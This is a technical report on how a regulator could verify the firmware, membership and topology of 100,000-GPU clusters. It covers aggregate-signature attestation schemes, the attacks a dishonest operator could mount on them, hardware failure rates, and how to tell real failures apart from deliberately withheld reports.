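Malware alone can't falsify SEDA's counts, because the code that computes them and the keys that authenticate them are in protected memory. The GPU equivalent would be to put the counting code in the measured firmware, where a parent would detect any change. But an attacker who extracts a device's keys can forge the results of that device and every device below it in the tree, as Asokan and colleagues acknowledge.

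In an example tree of nine devices, the root R has two children, A and B, each with three children. The owner has extracted B's keys, and A is honest.

| What happens | B's counts (sound, total) | R's counts (sound, total) | What the verifier concludes, including R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices are sound, and B is honest | 3, 3 | 8, 8 | Nine sound devices |
| One of B's children has altered firmware, and B is honest | 2, 3 | 7, 8 | One of nine devices failed |
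| B hides the altered firmware | 3, 3 | 8, 8 | Nine sound devices |
| B leaves out its three children | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | Six sound devices |
| B invents 1,000 extra children | 1,003, 1,003 | 1,008, 1,008 | 1,009 sound devices |

In the last two cases, SEDA's final check would fail if the verifier knew there were nine devices. A regulator may know the number only from the operator, who can then declare six or 1,009 and pass the check. R's signature is valid in every row because R correctly added the counts it received.

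The damage a compromised device can do depends on its position in the tree. In an eight-way tree of 100,000 devices, an average device has 5.6 others below it, while one directly below the root has about 12,500. An operator who has extracted keys from a few devices would therefore try to put those devices near the top. SEDA makes this easy, because each device takes as its parent whichever neighbour's request arrives first, and the operator controls the network.

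The verifier could instead assign the positions at random after choosing its nonce. This is possible in a data centre because any server can usually reach any other over the network, unlike in a wireless swarm. A particular device would then have an eight in 100,000 chance of landing directly below the root. However, a random tree does not follow the cables, so it gives no evidence of topology.

Asokan and colleagues propose having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, so that forging a child's results requires the keys of two neighbouring devices. This would help against a thief who captured a single sensor. But an owner who can extract keys from one GPU can probably extract them from two, and can make those two neighbours unless the verifier assigns the positions.

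A much better defence is for every GPU to sign its own report, which the devices above it only have to forward. B could no longer hide the altered firmware, because it doesn't have its child's key, and it could not invent 1,000 GPUs without 1,000 keys that the manufacturer has certified. This is LISA-α with a separate key pair for each device, so a physical attack on one device exposes only that device. The basic version of LISA uses one secret key for the whole swarm, and Carpent and colleagues point out that the same attack would then let the attacker impersonate every device and the verifier.

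B could still refuse to forward its children's reports. A verifier with a list of the expected identities will notice that three are missing and can request their reports by another route. It can't do this for chips the operator never listed, though signed neighbour lists like those in a Hopper server could expose some of them.

The drawback is that the verifier again has to check 100,000 signatures, which SEDA's tree was meant to avoid. SANA, a successor to SEDA, reduces this work by letting untrusted devices combine many signatures into one, as Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues describe in *PADS* (2018).

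## Compressing thousands of signatures into one

SANA builds on the BLS (Boneh, Lynn and Shacham) signature scheme. Anyone can multiply BLS signatures into one aggregate signature of the same size, even after the signers have gone offline. ECDSA, the scheme in current accelerators, has no such operation. Signers can also merge Schnorr signatures, another common type, but only by exchanging several rounds of messages while they sign, as Boneh, Drijvers and Neven explain in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* (2018).

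### Keys, signatures and pairings

BLS works in mathematical groups where raising an element to a power is easy, but finding the power from the result is infeasible. It also needs a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and satisfies

e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab).

Let g be a fixed public element of the second group.

1. A device picks a random secret number x and publishes the public key P = g^x.
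2. To sign a message m, it hashes m to an element H(m) of the first group and computes the signature σ = H(m)^x.
3. The verifier accepts the signature if e(σ, g) = e(H(m), P).

For a genuine signature, both sides equal e(H(m), g)^x, and the verifier can confirm this without knowing x.

To combine the signatures of n devices, anyone can compute σ = σ₁σ₂…σₙ. If the devices signed different messages, the verifier checks that

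e(σ, g) = e(H(m₁), P₁) · e(H(m₂), P₂) · … · e(H(mₙ), Pₙ),

which takes n + 1 pairings. If they all signed the same message, the verifier can multiply the public keys first and check that

e(σ, g) = e(H(m), P₁P₂…Pₙ),

which takes two pairings, however many devices signed.

This difference matters because pairings are slow. *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet specification, gives 2.7 ms as the time to check one BLS signature on a typical laptop, compared with 0.079 ms for an ECDSA signature of similar security. That is about 1.35 ms per pairing. Aggregating signatures on 100,000 different messages would therefore save space, but checking the aggregate would take about 135 seconds, roughly 17 times the eight seconds needed to check 100,000 separate ECDSA signatures.

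When every device signs the same message, the pairings take 2.7 ms, and the verifier spends most of its time multiplying the 100,000 public keys. The software that Ambrosin and colleagues used for SANA took 0.33 ms per multiplication on a small rented server, or 33 seconds for all the keys. But the verifier can multiply all the keys once in advance and then divide out the few whose devices didn't sign.

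### A statement that every device can sign

Attestation reports are not identical, since each one identifies its device and some include lists of neighbours. To get the two-pairing check, the devices would have to sign a common statement in addition to their usual reports. This could work as follows:

1. The verifier sends all devices a nonce and the version number of a policy, which lists the approved firmware.
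2. Each device produces its usual report. Its own measured firmware, or an attested neighbour, checks the report against the policy.
3. A coordinator puts the identity and report hash of every device that passed into a Merkle tree, where each parent is the hash of its two children. The single hash at the top is the membership root.
4. The coordinator sends each device the root and the hashes that connect the device's own entry to it. For 100,000 devices, that is 17 hashes.
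5. If its entry is correct, the device signs the nonce, the root and the result "passed policy 12" with its BLS key.
6. The coordinator multiplies the signatures and sends the verifier the root, the aggregate signature and a bitmap, a string of bits with a 1 for every device that signed.

The coordinator doesn't have to be trustworthy. It can leave devices out, but it can't add a signature from a device that didn't sign. Each signature attests only to the signer's own entry, because a device has no way to check the others.

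The verifier learns from the aggregate that 99,990 devices passed policy 12, but not which approved firmware version each one ran. If NVIDIA later disclosed a flaw in one of those versions, the regulator couldn't tell from the aggregate which GPUs were affected. If the operator had kept the individual reports, the regulator could demand them and check each one with 17 hashes, because the root covers the report hashes.

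A 0 in the bitmap also doesn't show whether the device is broken, switched off or running altered firmware. The root commits the operator to the neighbour lists but doesn't prove that the lists match each other. The verifier still needs the lists to check both ends of every link, so the common statement compresses the evidence for membership much better than the evidence for topology.

### The saving for 100,000 devices

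An ECDSA P-384 signature is 96 bytes. A BLS signature is 48 bytes with 96-byte public keys, or 96 bytes with 48-byte public keys.

| | Separate ECDSA P-384 signatures | One BLS aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 100,000 × 96 bytes = 9.6 MB | 48 or 96 bytes |
| Bitmap of signers | Not needed | 100,000 bits = 12.5 KB |
| Total | 9.6 MB | about 12.6 KB |

The aggregate is about 760 times smaller. The verifier also needs the public keys, which total 4.8 MB at 48 bytes each, but it can store them once and reuse them. Boneh, Bradley and colleagues recommend the smaller keys for aggregation because the keys soon take up more space than the signature.

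For a single regulator, this saving is small, because even the full reports from all 100,000 GPUs take less than a second to transfer. Aggregation helps more when many parties check the same result. If every GPU in the cluster had to confirm that all the others had passed before opening its fast links, sending 9.6 MB of separate signatures to each of the 100,000 GPUs would take 960 GB of traffic, compared with 1.26 GB for the aggregate. In an archive, a year of attestations at one per minute would take up about 5 TB as separate signatures and 6.6 GB as aggregates.

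### Rogue keys

Basic BLS aggregation has a serious weakness. Suppose an operator knows the public keys P₁ to P₁₀₀₀ of 1,000 genuine GPUs in another company's data centre. It picks a number β and registers one extra key,

P* = g^β · (P₁P₂…P₁₀₀₀)^(−1).

The product of all 1,001 keys is now g^β. The operator can compute σ = H(m)^β by itself, and the common-message check will accept it as the signature of all 1,001 devices, although none of the 1,000 GPUs signed anything. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack.

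There are three standard cures:

- *Proof of possession.* Each device signs its own public key when it enrols, using a different hash function from the one for ordinary messages. The operator can't do this for P*, because it doesn't know the matching secret number. Checking 100,000 proofs would take one laptop core about four and a half minutes, once.
- *Different messages.* Each device puts its public key in front of the message before signing. This makes all the messages different, so the check needs n + 1 pairings again.
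- *Weighted keys.* Boneh, Drijvers and Neven hash the complete list of public keys to get a number tᵢ between 1 and 2^128 for each signer. The aggregate signature becomes the product of all σᵢ^tᵢ and the combined key the product of all Pᵢ^tᵢ. Changing P* changes all of these numbers, so the operator can't choose a P* that cancels the other keys.

Weighted keys need no enrolment and keep the two-pairing check. But the weights depend on the list of signers, so if one GPU drops out, every weight changes, and devices in a tree can't combine signatures until the list is final. A verifier with a fixed list of possible signers can avoid this by setting the weights once for the whole list. Since GPUs would have to enrol anyway, proof of possession is the simpler choice. Boneh, Bradley and colleagues warn that without proof of possession, the common-message check gives no protection against forgery.

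### Paying only for the exceptions

If a few devices run outdated firmware, they can't truthfully sign the common statement. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) handles this with optimistic aggregate signatures, whose overhead grows with the number of exceptions.

1. The network's owner gives each device a BLS key pair and a certificate. It gives the verifier the product of all public keys and a signed token with the approved software hashes.
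2. The verifier sends the token and a nonce to any aggregator, which passes them on through the network.
3. Each device measures its software. If the hash is on the approved list, the device signs a default message M, which contains the nonce and a hash of the list. Otherwise, it signs the nonce and its actual software hash.
4. The aggregators multiply the signatures and merge the lists of exceptions.

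Let K be the product of all public keys, except those of the exceptions and of any devices that didn't respond. If the exceptions run μ different software versions, and Kᵢ is the product of the keys of the devices that signed version mᵢ, the verifier checks that

e(σ, g) = e(H(M), K) · e(H(m₁), K₁) · … · e(H(mμ), Kμ).

This takes μ + 2 pairings, however many devices there are. The answer is 32 + 32w + 20μ bytes for w exceptions. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs where 50 run two outdated versions, that is 1,672 bytes and four pairings, and the verifier learns which 50 they are. For a cluster this size, the list of exceptions is shorter than a bitmap if it has fewer than about 390 entries.

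Signing took 2.2 seconds on a small embedded processor, and combining two signatures took 86 ms. On the rented server, signing took 8 ms and combining 0.32 ms. In a simulation with delays based on these timings, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds. SANA was up to several seconds slower than SEDA, but about 1.5 seconds slower when the aggregators were more powerful.

In return, the aggregators need no secure hardware. A dishonest aggregator can spoil the result but can't forge a device's signature, and extracting one device's key affects only that device. A cluster operator could therefore use its ordinary servers as aggregators without the regulator having to trust them.

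Two parts of the design would have to change for a regulator to use it. As with SEDA, the manufacturer would have to certify the keys instead of the owner. The design also requires the owner to issue a token before each verifier can attest the network. This protects small devices from floods of requests, but it would let an operator refuse an inspection.

*CoRA*, a later scheme for sensor networks, combines algebraic authentication codes instead of signatures, so checking the result takes less computation. But anyone who can check these codes generally has the secrets needed to produce them, so the result would not convince the other side of a treaty.

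### Ethereum's validators

The blockchain Ethereum already aggregates BLS signatures at about this scale. Its validators, who have deposited money for the right to vote on new blocks, sign their votes with BLS keys. *Quantum Disruption* (2025), a survey of how quantum computers would affect blockchains, reports that Ethereum combines thousands of signatures on the same message into one 96-byte signature. Around 30,000 validators vote in each 12-second slot, so without aggregation every participating computer would have to receive and check about 2.9 MB of signatures per slot.

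Ethereum's design closely resembles the common-statement design. Small committees of validators sign identical votes, aggregators multiply the signatures, and a bitmap records who signed. Each validator also signs its deposit when it registers, which serves as proof of possession.

However, an Ethereum validator is just a key with a deposit, so one company can run thousands of validators on a single computer. The signatures look the same as they would from thousands of computers. This is fine for Ethereum, because its security depends on how much money honest validators have deposited. A regulator counting GPUs needs a manufacturer's certificate that ties each key to one chip, which BLS can't provide.

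### Adding a key that aggregates

The attestation keys in NVIDIA's GPUs and switches use ECDSA P-384, but the chips could get a second key for BLS without new silicon. The GPU's security processor would derive the BLS key the same way as the attestation key, and sign a certificate for it with the attestation key. The verifier would check each certificate and proof of possession once, and after that it would check only the aggregate signatures.

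Altered firmware would change the BLS key too, so a signature from the enrolled key is evidence that the approved firmware is running. Firmware updates also change the key, so every GPU would have to enrol again after each update. The manufacturer would have to write the BLS code, and the security processor may have no circuits to speed up BLS. On the laptop in the draft specification, BLS signing took ten times as long as ECDSA signing, but still only 0.37 ms.

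Alternatively, a verifier can keep the ECDSA signatures and use a Merkle tree to check a sample. The operator sends the root of a tree over all 100,000 signed reports. The root alone is no evidence that any report is valid, so the verifier picks 3,000 reports at random and requests them, along with the hashes that connect them to the root. The signatures and hashes total about 2.7 MB, excluding the reports themselves. The sample could easily miss a few bad reports. If ten were missing or invalid, the chance of catching at least one would be about 26%.

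### Signatures that survive quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could derive a BLS secret key from the public key and forge signatures. The same is true of ECDSA, so adding a BLS key alongside an ECDSA key would not make current chips more vulnerable. Such a computer also wouldn't invalidate a live attestation that a regulator has already checked. But stored aggregates would lose their value as evidence for third parties, since anyone with the computer could forge new ones. Manufacturers designing roots of trust for long-lived chips would probably prefer a scheme without this weakness.

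They would then lose easy aggregation. *Quantum Disruption* finds nothing comparable to BLS aggregation in the three post-quantum schemes that the US standards institute NIST has adopted, and Ethereum's page on its post-quantum plans, *snark aggregation*, reports the same for every known post-quantum scheme. Ethereum intends to use succinct proofs instead. A prover runs a program that checks all the signatures, then produces a short proof that every check succeeded. Checking the proof takes much less work than rerunning the program.

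Ethereum's candidate signature scheme, XMSS, relies only on hash functions, which quantum computers are not expected to break. Each signer prepares one-time keys and uses them in order. If it uses one twice, an attacker may be able to forge signatures, so the signer must keep a reliable count of the keys it has used. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* describes this as manageable for Ethereum because each validator signs exactly once per epoch, a fixed period of several minutes.

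Key reuse is harder to prevent when the GPU's operator is dishonest. If the operator could restore an old copy of the chip's memory, the chip would reuse its one-time keys, so it would have to keep its count of used keys in storage that nobody can rewind. Running out of keys is less of a problem, since about four million would last eight years at one attestation per minute.

In May 2026 benchmarks on one Apple M4 Max processor, leanEthereum's *leanVM*, a program that produces such proofs, processed 1,319 XMSS signatures per second with a 338 KiB proof, or 961 per second with a 228 KiB proof. If an unproven mathematical conjecture holds, the proofs shrink to 176 and 126 KiB. All four sizes exceed the "tens of kilobytes" that *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives as typical, but that paper still rates this approach the most credible published replacement for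 BLS in blockchains.

At 1,319 signatures per second, one such processor would need 76 seconds for 100,000. The example command in the documentation combines 1,550 signatures. At 338 KiB per proof, 65 batches of that size would produce about 22 MB of proofs, more than twice the size of the ECDSA signatures they would replace. The prover therefore also has to prove that the 65 proofs are valid. LambdaClass's *ethlambda* reports that when a post-quantum Ethereum test network introduced this step, LambdaClass's node began to miss its time slots under the extra work, until its engineers made aggregation about three times faster.

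A regulator could wait several minutes, so this speed would be less of a problem than it is for Ethereum. SLH-DSA, a standardised hash-based scheme, is slower to check, but it needs no count of past signatures, so it would suit chips whose memory the operator might rewind. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (2026), a post to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers, describes a prototype that uses general-purpose proving software to prove many SLH-DSA signature checks.

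Other researchers use signatures based on a different type of mathematical problem, involving lattices. *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, cites a proof of about 74 KB for 10,000 signatures in Falcon, one such scheme. Ten of these proofs, about 740 KB in total, would cover the cluster.

In *QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, 2026), all parties first agree on a statement, and each then signs only a few symbols of an error-correcting encoding of it, without using succinct proofs. The goal is to cut the size and work for each party by more than a factor of ten. However, QUASI assumes that fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt and that honest parties sign only one statement in each context. It suits a group that wants to vouch for a result to outsiders better than a regulator that wants an independent signature from every chip.

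| Method | Size for 100,000 devices, without the reports | What the chips need | Safe against quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ECDSA signatures | 9.6 MB | Nothing new | No |
| Merkle root with 3,000 samples | 2.7 MB | Nothing new | No, with ECDSA |
| BLS key certified by the ECDSA key | 12.6 KB | New firmware | No |
| XMSS with succinct proofs (leanEthereum) | About 22 MB in 65 batches, or a few hundred KB after combining them | New keys and a count that can't be rewound | Yes |
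| Falcon with lattice proofs (Nevado and colleagues) | 740 KB in ten batches | New keys | Yes |

BLS aggregates are smaller, but a succinct proof, unlike an aggregate signature, can cover more than signature checks. The program inside the proof could apply the policy to 100,000 different reports, compare the neighbour lists at both ends of every link, reject duplicate identities and output a single result. The devices would not need to sign a common statement, and the regulator would not need the full reports to check that the lists match. The operator could run the prover itself, because it can't produce a valid proof of a check that failed. If the proof system also hides its inputs, the operator would not have to reveal the cluster's layout.

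In principle, this would work with the ECDSA signatures that accelerators already produce, but the amount of computation is the obstacle. Ethereum's developers chose hash-based signatures partly because they take little computation to check inside a proof, while the large-number arithmetic of ECDSA P-384 takes much more. The program would also have to hash the full gigabyte of reports.

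## Failures, repairs and missing reports

A 0 in an aggregate signature's bitmap may mean that the GPU is broken or that the operator is keeping it from reporting. Missing reports are rare enough in an eight-GPU server to investigate every one, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs always has some out of service, so a verifier first has to know how many missing reports are normal.

### How often the hardware fails

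*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar work, and the other 419 were unexpected. The run used 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unreliable network links. That makes about eight unexpected interruptions a day, or 0.47 a day for every 1,000 GPUs.

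*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from Meta, where a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server has eight GPUs, that is 0.29 a day for every 1,000 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to hardware in both the older and newer data.

| Cause of the interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Newer job, about 32,000 GPUs |
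|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the PCIe bus | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

(The Llama 3 paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but its counts add up to 419, and 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

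Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPUs to fixing particular failure modes and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. They traced the 37 interruptions caused by silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without raising an error, to only seven servers. This sometimes took days of investigation.

*L4* (2025), a study of 428 failed training runs on another operator's platform, also found that hardware was the most common cause of failure. Network faults were the most common hardware problem there, whereas switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions to Meta's newer job.

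Failure rates vary even more than the causes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, about six times the Llama 3 rate per GPU. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, about 90 times the Llama 3 rate per GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two and a half years of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The logs show 63,253 errors on its 848 Ampere GPUs (the generation before the H100), about 180 times the Llama 3 rate per GPU.

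Most of this gap probably comes from what each study counts. The Llama 3 figure covers events that interrupted one job. The Delta figure covers every serious error in the logs, and a single GPU produced 99% of the errors in the largest category. A regulator who asks operators for their "failure rate" without defining a failure could get answers from equally honest operators that differ by a factor of 100.

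Failure rates also don't scale in proportion to GPU count. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Scaling up the Llama 3 rate proportionally gives 47 a day, and scaling up the rate from Salpekar and colleagues' own 32,000-GPU job gives only 29.

### How many GPUs are away at once

The number of missing reports depends as much on repairs as on failures. If f servers fail each day, each has eight GPUs, and a repair takes R days on average, then the average number of GPUs away is

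8 × f × R.

With 47 failures a day and two-day repairs, that is about 750 GPUs, or 0.75% of the cluster.

| Average time away | GPUs away at 47 failures a day | GPUs away at 80 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 hours | 5 | 8 |
| 5 hours | 80 | 130 |
| 2 days | 750 | 1,280 |
| 14 days | 5,300 | 9,000 |

The first row uses Delta's average. Most of its repairs were resets or reboots, though some servers were unavailable for up to 48 hours. The second row comes from *SIGMA* (2025), which covers a platform with about 2,000 accelerators. Over several months, automation cut the average time to return a faulty server to service from 55.5 hours to 5.0. This is a best case that assumes replacements are immediately available. In practice, the platform mostly had to wait for an outside company to service its accelerators.

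The last row is a guess at what happens if every failure needs repair by the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing vendor repair. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated diagnosis system at Google cut downtime on its GPU platforms by 18.3%. A similar cut would reduce the 750 GPUs to about 610.

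The two-day example probably overstates how many GPUs are broken. Software bugs, server maintenance, kernel faults and reboots caused a quarter of the interruptions in Meta's newer job, and a server can usually return to service quickly after one of these.

### Accepting k reports out of n

The simplest way to handle missing reports is to set a threshold. The verifier accepts the cluster if at least k of its n listed devices send valid reports. With n = 100,000 and k = 99,000, any 1% of the devices can fail to do so.

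An allowance of 1% is a sensible choice for avoiding false alarms. In the two-day example, 94 servers are away on average. If failures are independent, that number has a standard deviation of about ten, and the cluster would exceed the allowance of 125 servers in roughly one check out of 1,000.

The allowance is poor evidence because it permits 1,000 missing chips whatever the reason. An operator who repairs servers in five hours has only about 80 GPUs out of service and can withhold reports from another 920 permanently. At their full theoretical speed, 920 H100s would reach the superintelligence draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in less than two weeks.

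Threshold signatures, which any k of n key holders can produce together, would enforce the same rule cryptographically. But they usually hide who signed, so the bitmap is more useful. It at least lets a verifier check whether the same 920 GPUs are missing every time.

### How collective schemes handle silence

In a tree, a dead device also cuts off the devices below it. Each parent needs a timeout, and the timeouts have to be shorter further down the tree. Otherwise, a parent would still be waiting for a dead child when its own parent gave up on it. The orphaned devices then have to find a new parent. Sfyrakis and Gross describe DADS, a scheme that restructures the network around compromised devices. If the reports carry identities, the verifier can avoid counting a relocated branch twice.

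Failures during a run matter little in a data centre, because at 47 failures a day, a ten-second run has about a 0.5% chance of including one. The larger problem is the 750 GPUs that were already absent, if the tree still includes them. Each device in the eight-way tree has an average of 5.6 others below it, so these GPUs could cut off roughly 4,000 working ones. The verifier therefore needs an up-to-date list of absences before it builds the tree.

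PADS avoids the tree altogether. Ambrosin and colleagues designed it for devices such as drones, which move in and out of radio range:

1. At a set time, every device measures its own software and compares the result with a stored list of approved versions.
2. It records the result as two bits, 10 for healthy or 00 for compromised, and enters 11, meaning unknown, for every other device.
3. It repeatedly broadcasts its list and combines it with its neighbours' lists, keeping the lowest value for each device.
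4. The verifier asks any one device for the final list.

Each GPU can keep a list with two bits per GPU, where 10 means healthy, 00 means compromised and 11 means unknown. Suppose A is healthy, B is compromised and C is out of reach. A starts with 10 11 11 and B with 11 00 11. After A and B exchange lists, both have 10 00 11. For 100,000 GPUs, such a list would take up 25 KB.

In a simulation of about 8,200 moving devices, 95% of the reachable devices had results for 95% of the reachable devices in less than 70 seconds. This coverage measure resembles a k-of-n threshold, but it leaves out devices that never respond. Those devices keep the status 11, and Ambrosin and colleagues suggest that a cautious verifier could treat them as compromised. In a large cluster, such a verifier would treat hundreds of broken GPUs as compromised every day.

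The basic version of PADS also uses the same secret key for all devices. An owner who extracted the key from one GPU could enter 10 for any silent chip, and the rule in step 3 would spread that entry through the cluster because 10 is lower than 11.

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, separate the measurement from its collection. A device measures itself on a schedule and stores each result as

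(t, H(mem), MAC(t, H(mem))),

where t is the time, H(mem) a hash of its memory, and MAC an authentication code computed with the device's secret key. It keeps the latest n results and overwrites the oldest. If it takes a measurement every T minutes, the verifier has to collect the results at least every n × T minutes to avoid losing any. With one measurement every ten minutes and room for 1,008, a weekly visit is enough. Malware can delete or alter the stored results, but can't forge new ones, so the verifier notices the damage at the next collection.

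For a GPU, such a history could distinguish a lost network connection from a loss of power, because a GPU that was only disconnected can deliver all its measurements later, while one without power will have a gap in its record. ERASMUS relies on a clock that software can't change, but a cluster's owner can also tamper with the hardware around the chip. The owner could also run altered firmware between two measurements, though Carpent and colleagues suggest that measuring at irregular intervals would make this harder.

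DARPA, which Sfyrakis and Gross describe, treats a device's absence as a sign of possible tampering. Devices exchange heartbeats, short messages that prove their presence, at regular intervals. The scheme assumes that an attacker has to take a device offline to tamper with it physically. If the attack lasts longer than the interval, the device misses a heartbeat, and the verifier finds the gap in the logs.

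Permanently excluding devices that go offline works when this rarely happens. In the example cluster, 47 servers a day go offline for two days each, which may be long enough to tamper with a chip. Excluding them all would remove 376 GPUs a day from the cluster, so a verifier would have to treat a long absence as a reason to examine the server when it returns. If inspectors opened 5% of the returning servers, or two or three a day, they would have a 64% chance of examining at least one of 20 that the operator had altered.

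### A membership record

O'Gara and colleagues point out that any method of verifying a cluster has to allow for the replacement of broken units. One way to do this is to keep a membership record, a log of every chip that joins, leaves or returns. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so that the operator couldn't change earlier entries unnoticed. At the end of each reporting period, such as a day, the operator would send the verifier the new entries.

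| Event | Who signs | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The GPU and its neighbours | Identity, certificate and ports, plus the identity of the failed unit if this is a replacement |
| Daily report | The GPU | The verifier's nonce, firmware, neighbours and a running count of operations |
| Planned departure | The GPU | Its latest count, the reason and the expected date of return |
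| Sudden failure | The devices at the other end of its links | When the links went silent, with a cause that the operator adds later |
| Return | The GPU | Firmware, neighbours, its current count and any measurements it stored while away |
| Permanent removal | The manufacturer, a repair company or an inspector | Identity of the unit and confirmation that they received or destroyed it |

The verifier then sorts the listed GPUs into those that reported, those with an open absence, and those with no explanation. On a typical day, 99,250 might have reported and 750 might have an open absence. The verifier needs no flat allowance for missing reports, because the number of unexplained GPUs should be zero.

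Each absence would also have a deadline, after which the operator has to present the GPU, working or not. A dead GPU can't sign a record of its own removal, so someone other than the operator has to confirm that it is dead. Each replacement should also be tied to the failed unit, because otherwise an operator could report a healthy GPU as broken, install a new one in its place, and move the old one to another building.

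The record must also cover links. Delta's logs contain 2,987 NVLink errors over the two and a half years, 35 of which affected all eight GPUs in a server at once. A GPU with a failed link can often still sign, but its neighbour list may no longer match its previous one. The verifier should then expect an entry in the record that explains the change.

Operators normally decide for themselves what counts as broken. In the cluster that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, the management software has the GPUs multiply two arrays before each job and withdraws the server if this fails. Users can also withdraw a server by hand. Many withdrawn GPUs could still sign a report, so the record should require one from every GPU that can.

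Operators could quickly report the cause of a failure. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But the tool belongs to the operator, so the verifier would still need to test its findings.

### Separating failure from deliberate silence

A verifier can use the record to test whether the absences look like ordinary failures. Suppose it knows that 47 servers fail per day on average. Over 30 days, it expects 1,410 departures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is √1,410, or about 38, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 1,520 departures.

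An operator could then add about 110 false failures a month without triggering the alarm. If each lasted two days, they would hide an average of seven or eight servers at any time, or about 60 GPUs, compared with 1,000 under the flat 1% allowance.

The operator could try fewer but longer absences instead. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, as is commonly assumed, only about one repair in 1,100 takes longer than two weeks. The verifier would expect one or two such cases a month, so 40 servers that all stayed away for two weeks would stand out. Servers secretly training together also need to be away at the same time and would benefit from fast links between them, so the verifier can look for simultaneous absences concentrated in the same racks.

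Real failures are less regular than this. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, distinguishes random from systematic failures. Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers, which shows how strongly failures can concentrate in a few machines. If such concentration doubled the standard deviation, the operator could hide about 120 GPUs instead of 60.

The test breaks down if the verifier doesn't know the true failure rate. If a cluster really has 29 failures a day but the operator persuades the verifier that 80 is normal, the 51 false failures a day would hide about 800 GPUs. Both rates come from the same company's data, so neither would look absurd. The verifier could compare operators with similar hardware, or ask manufacturers how many units they have repaired for each operator.

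In the second case, every failure is real but the repairs are shorter than the operator claims. If a server is working again after five hours but the operator reports it back after two days, the operator can use it secretly for 43 hours. At 47 failures a day, this makes about 670 GPUs available for secret work at any time.

The running count of operations would expose both tricks. If a GPU had supposedly been in repair for two days but was running the whole time, the report required on its return would show that its count had risen by two days' worth of operations. This requires a secure meter whose count the operator can't rewind.

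### The cost to running jobs

Most large jobs train in lockstep, so when one GPU fails, the others must all stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta still spent more than 90% of the Llama 3 run on useful training. But at 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that each restart takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They divide the job into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, and restart only the group with the failure. This shortens the stall to three minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

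Attestation could easily undo some of this gain. If the GPUs had to wait for a full check of the cluster after every failure, each minute of waiting would waste 1/18 of the time, or 5.6 percentage points. The verifier should only require a new report from the replacement and its neighbours before the job continues. The rest of the cluster can wait for the daily report, including the thousands of GPUs that drop out of the job for a few minutes when their group restarts, because they still have power and remain members of the cluster.

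Spare machines shorten the stall further. According to Salpekar and colleagues, finding replacements can take up to five minutes if the job first returns all its GPUs to the company's cloud, and much less if a few spares are standing by. The team that trained *K2*, a 65-billion-parameter model, kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and concluded that it would need 160 spares if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 40 if it took five minutes. They assumed a 1% hourly GPU failure rate, at which no more than about five GPUs would be out of service at once, so most of the 160 spares would seem to make up for lost time.

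A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 5 to 20% spares would have 5,000 to 20,000 spare GPUs, many times the number in repair. Operators have a good reason to own spares, but no reason to exempt them from reporting, because they are working GPUs. The verifier should enrol spares on delivery and require the same daily reports from them as from the other GPUs. A spare that has already passed attestation can then replace a failed GPU without delaying the job, and its count of operations will show whether it was idle.

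## How much work the verifier has to do

The membership record needs a daily report from every GPU, and some verifiers may want reports more often. Suppose a regulator oversees ten clusters of 100,000 GPUs each, and every GPU reports every five minutes. The regulator then receives about 3,333 reports per second (1,000,000 ÷ 300), which one large server could check. Most of the regulator's work would come from the reports that fail the check.

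### From evidence to verdict

The verifier has to receive the evidence, check the certificates and their revocation status, compare the measurements with reference values, check the topology, store the results and follow up on any failures.

The 64 hashes in an H100's report take up about 3 KB at 48 bytes each. Five certificates of roughly 1 KB each bring the total to 8 KB, so 10 KB per GPU is a reasonable allowance. (Verification services often take evidence as text instead of raw bytes, which adds a third.)

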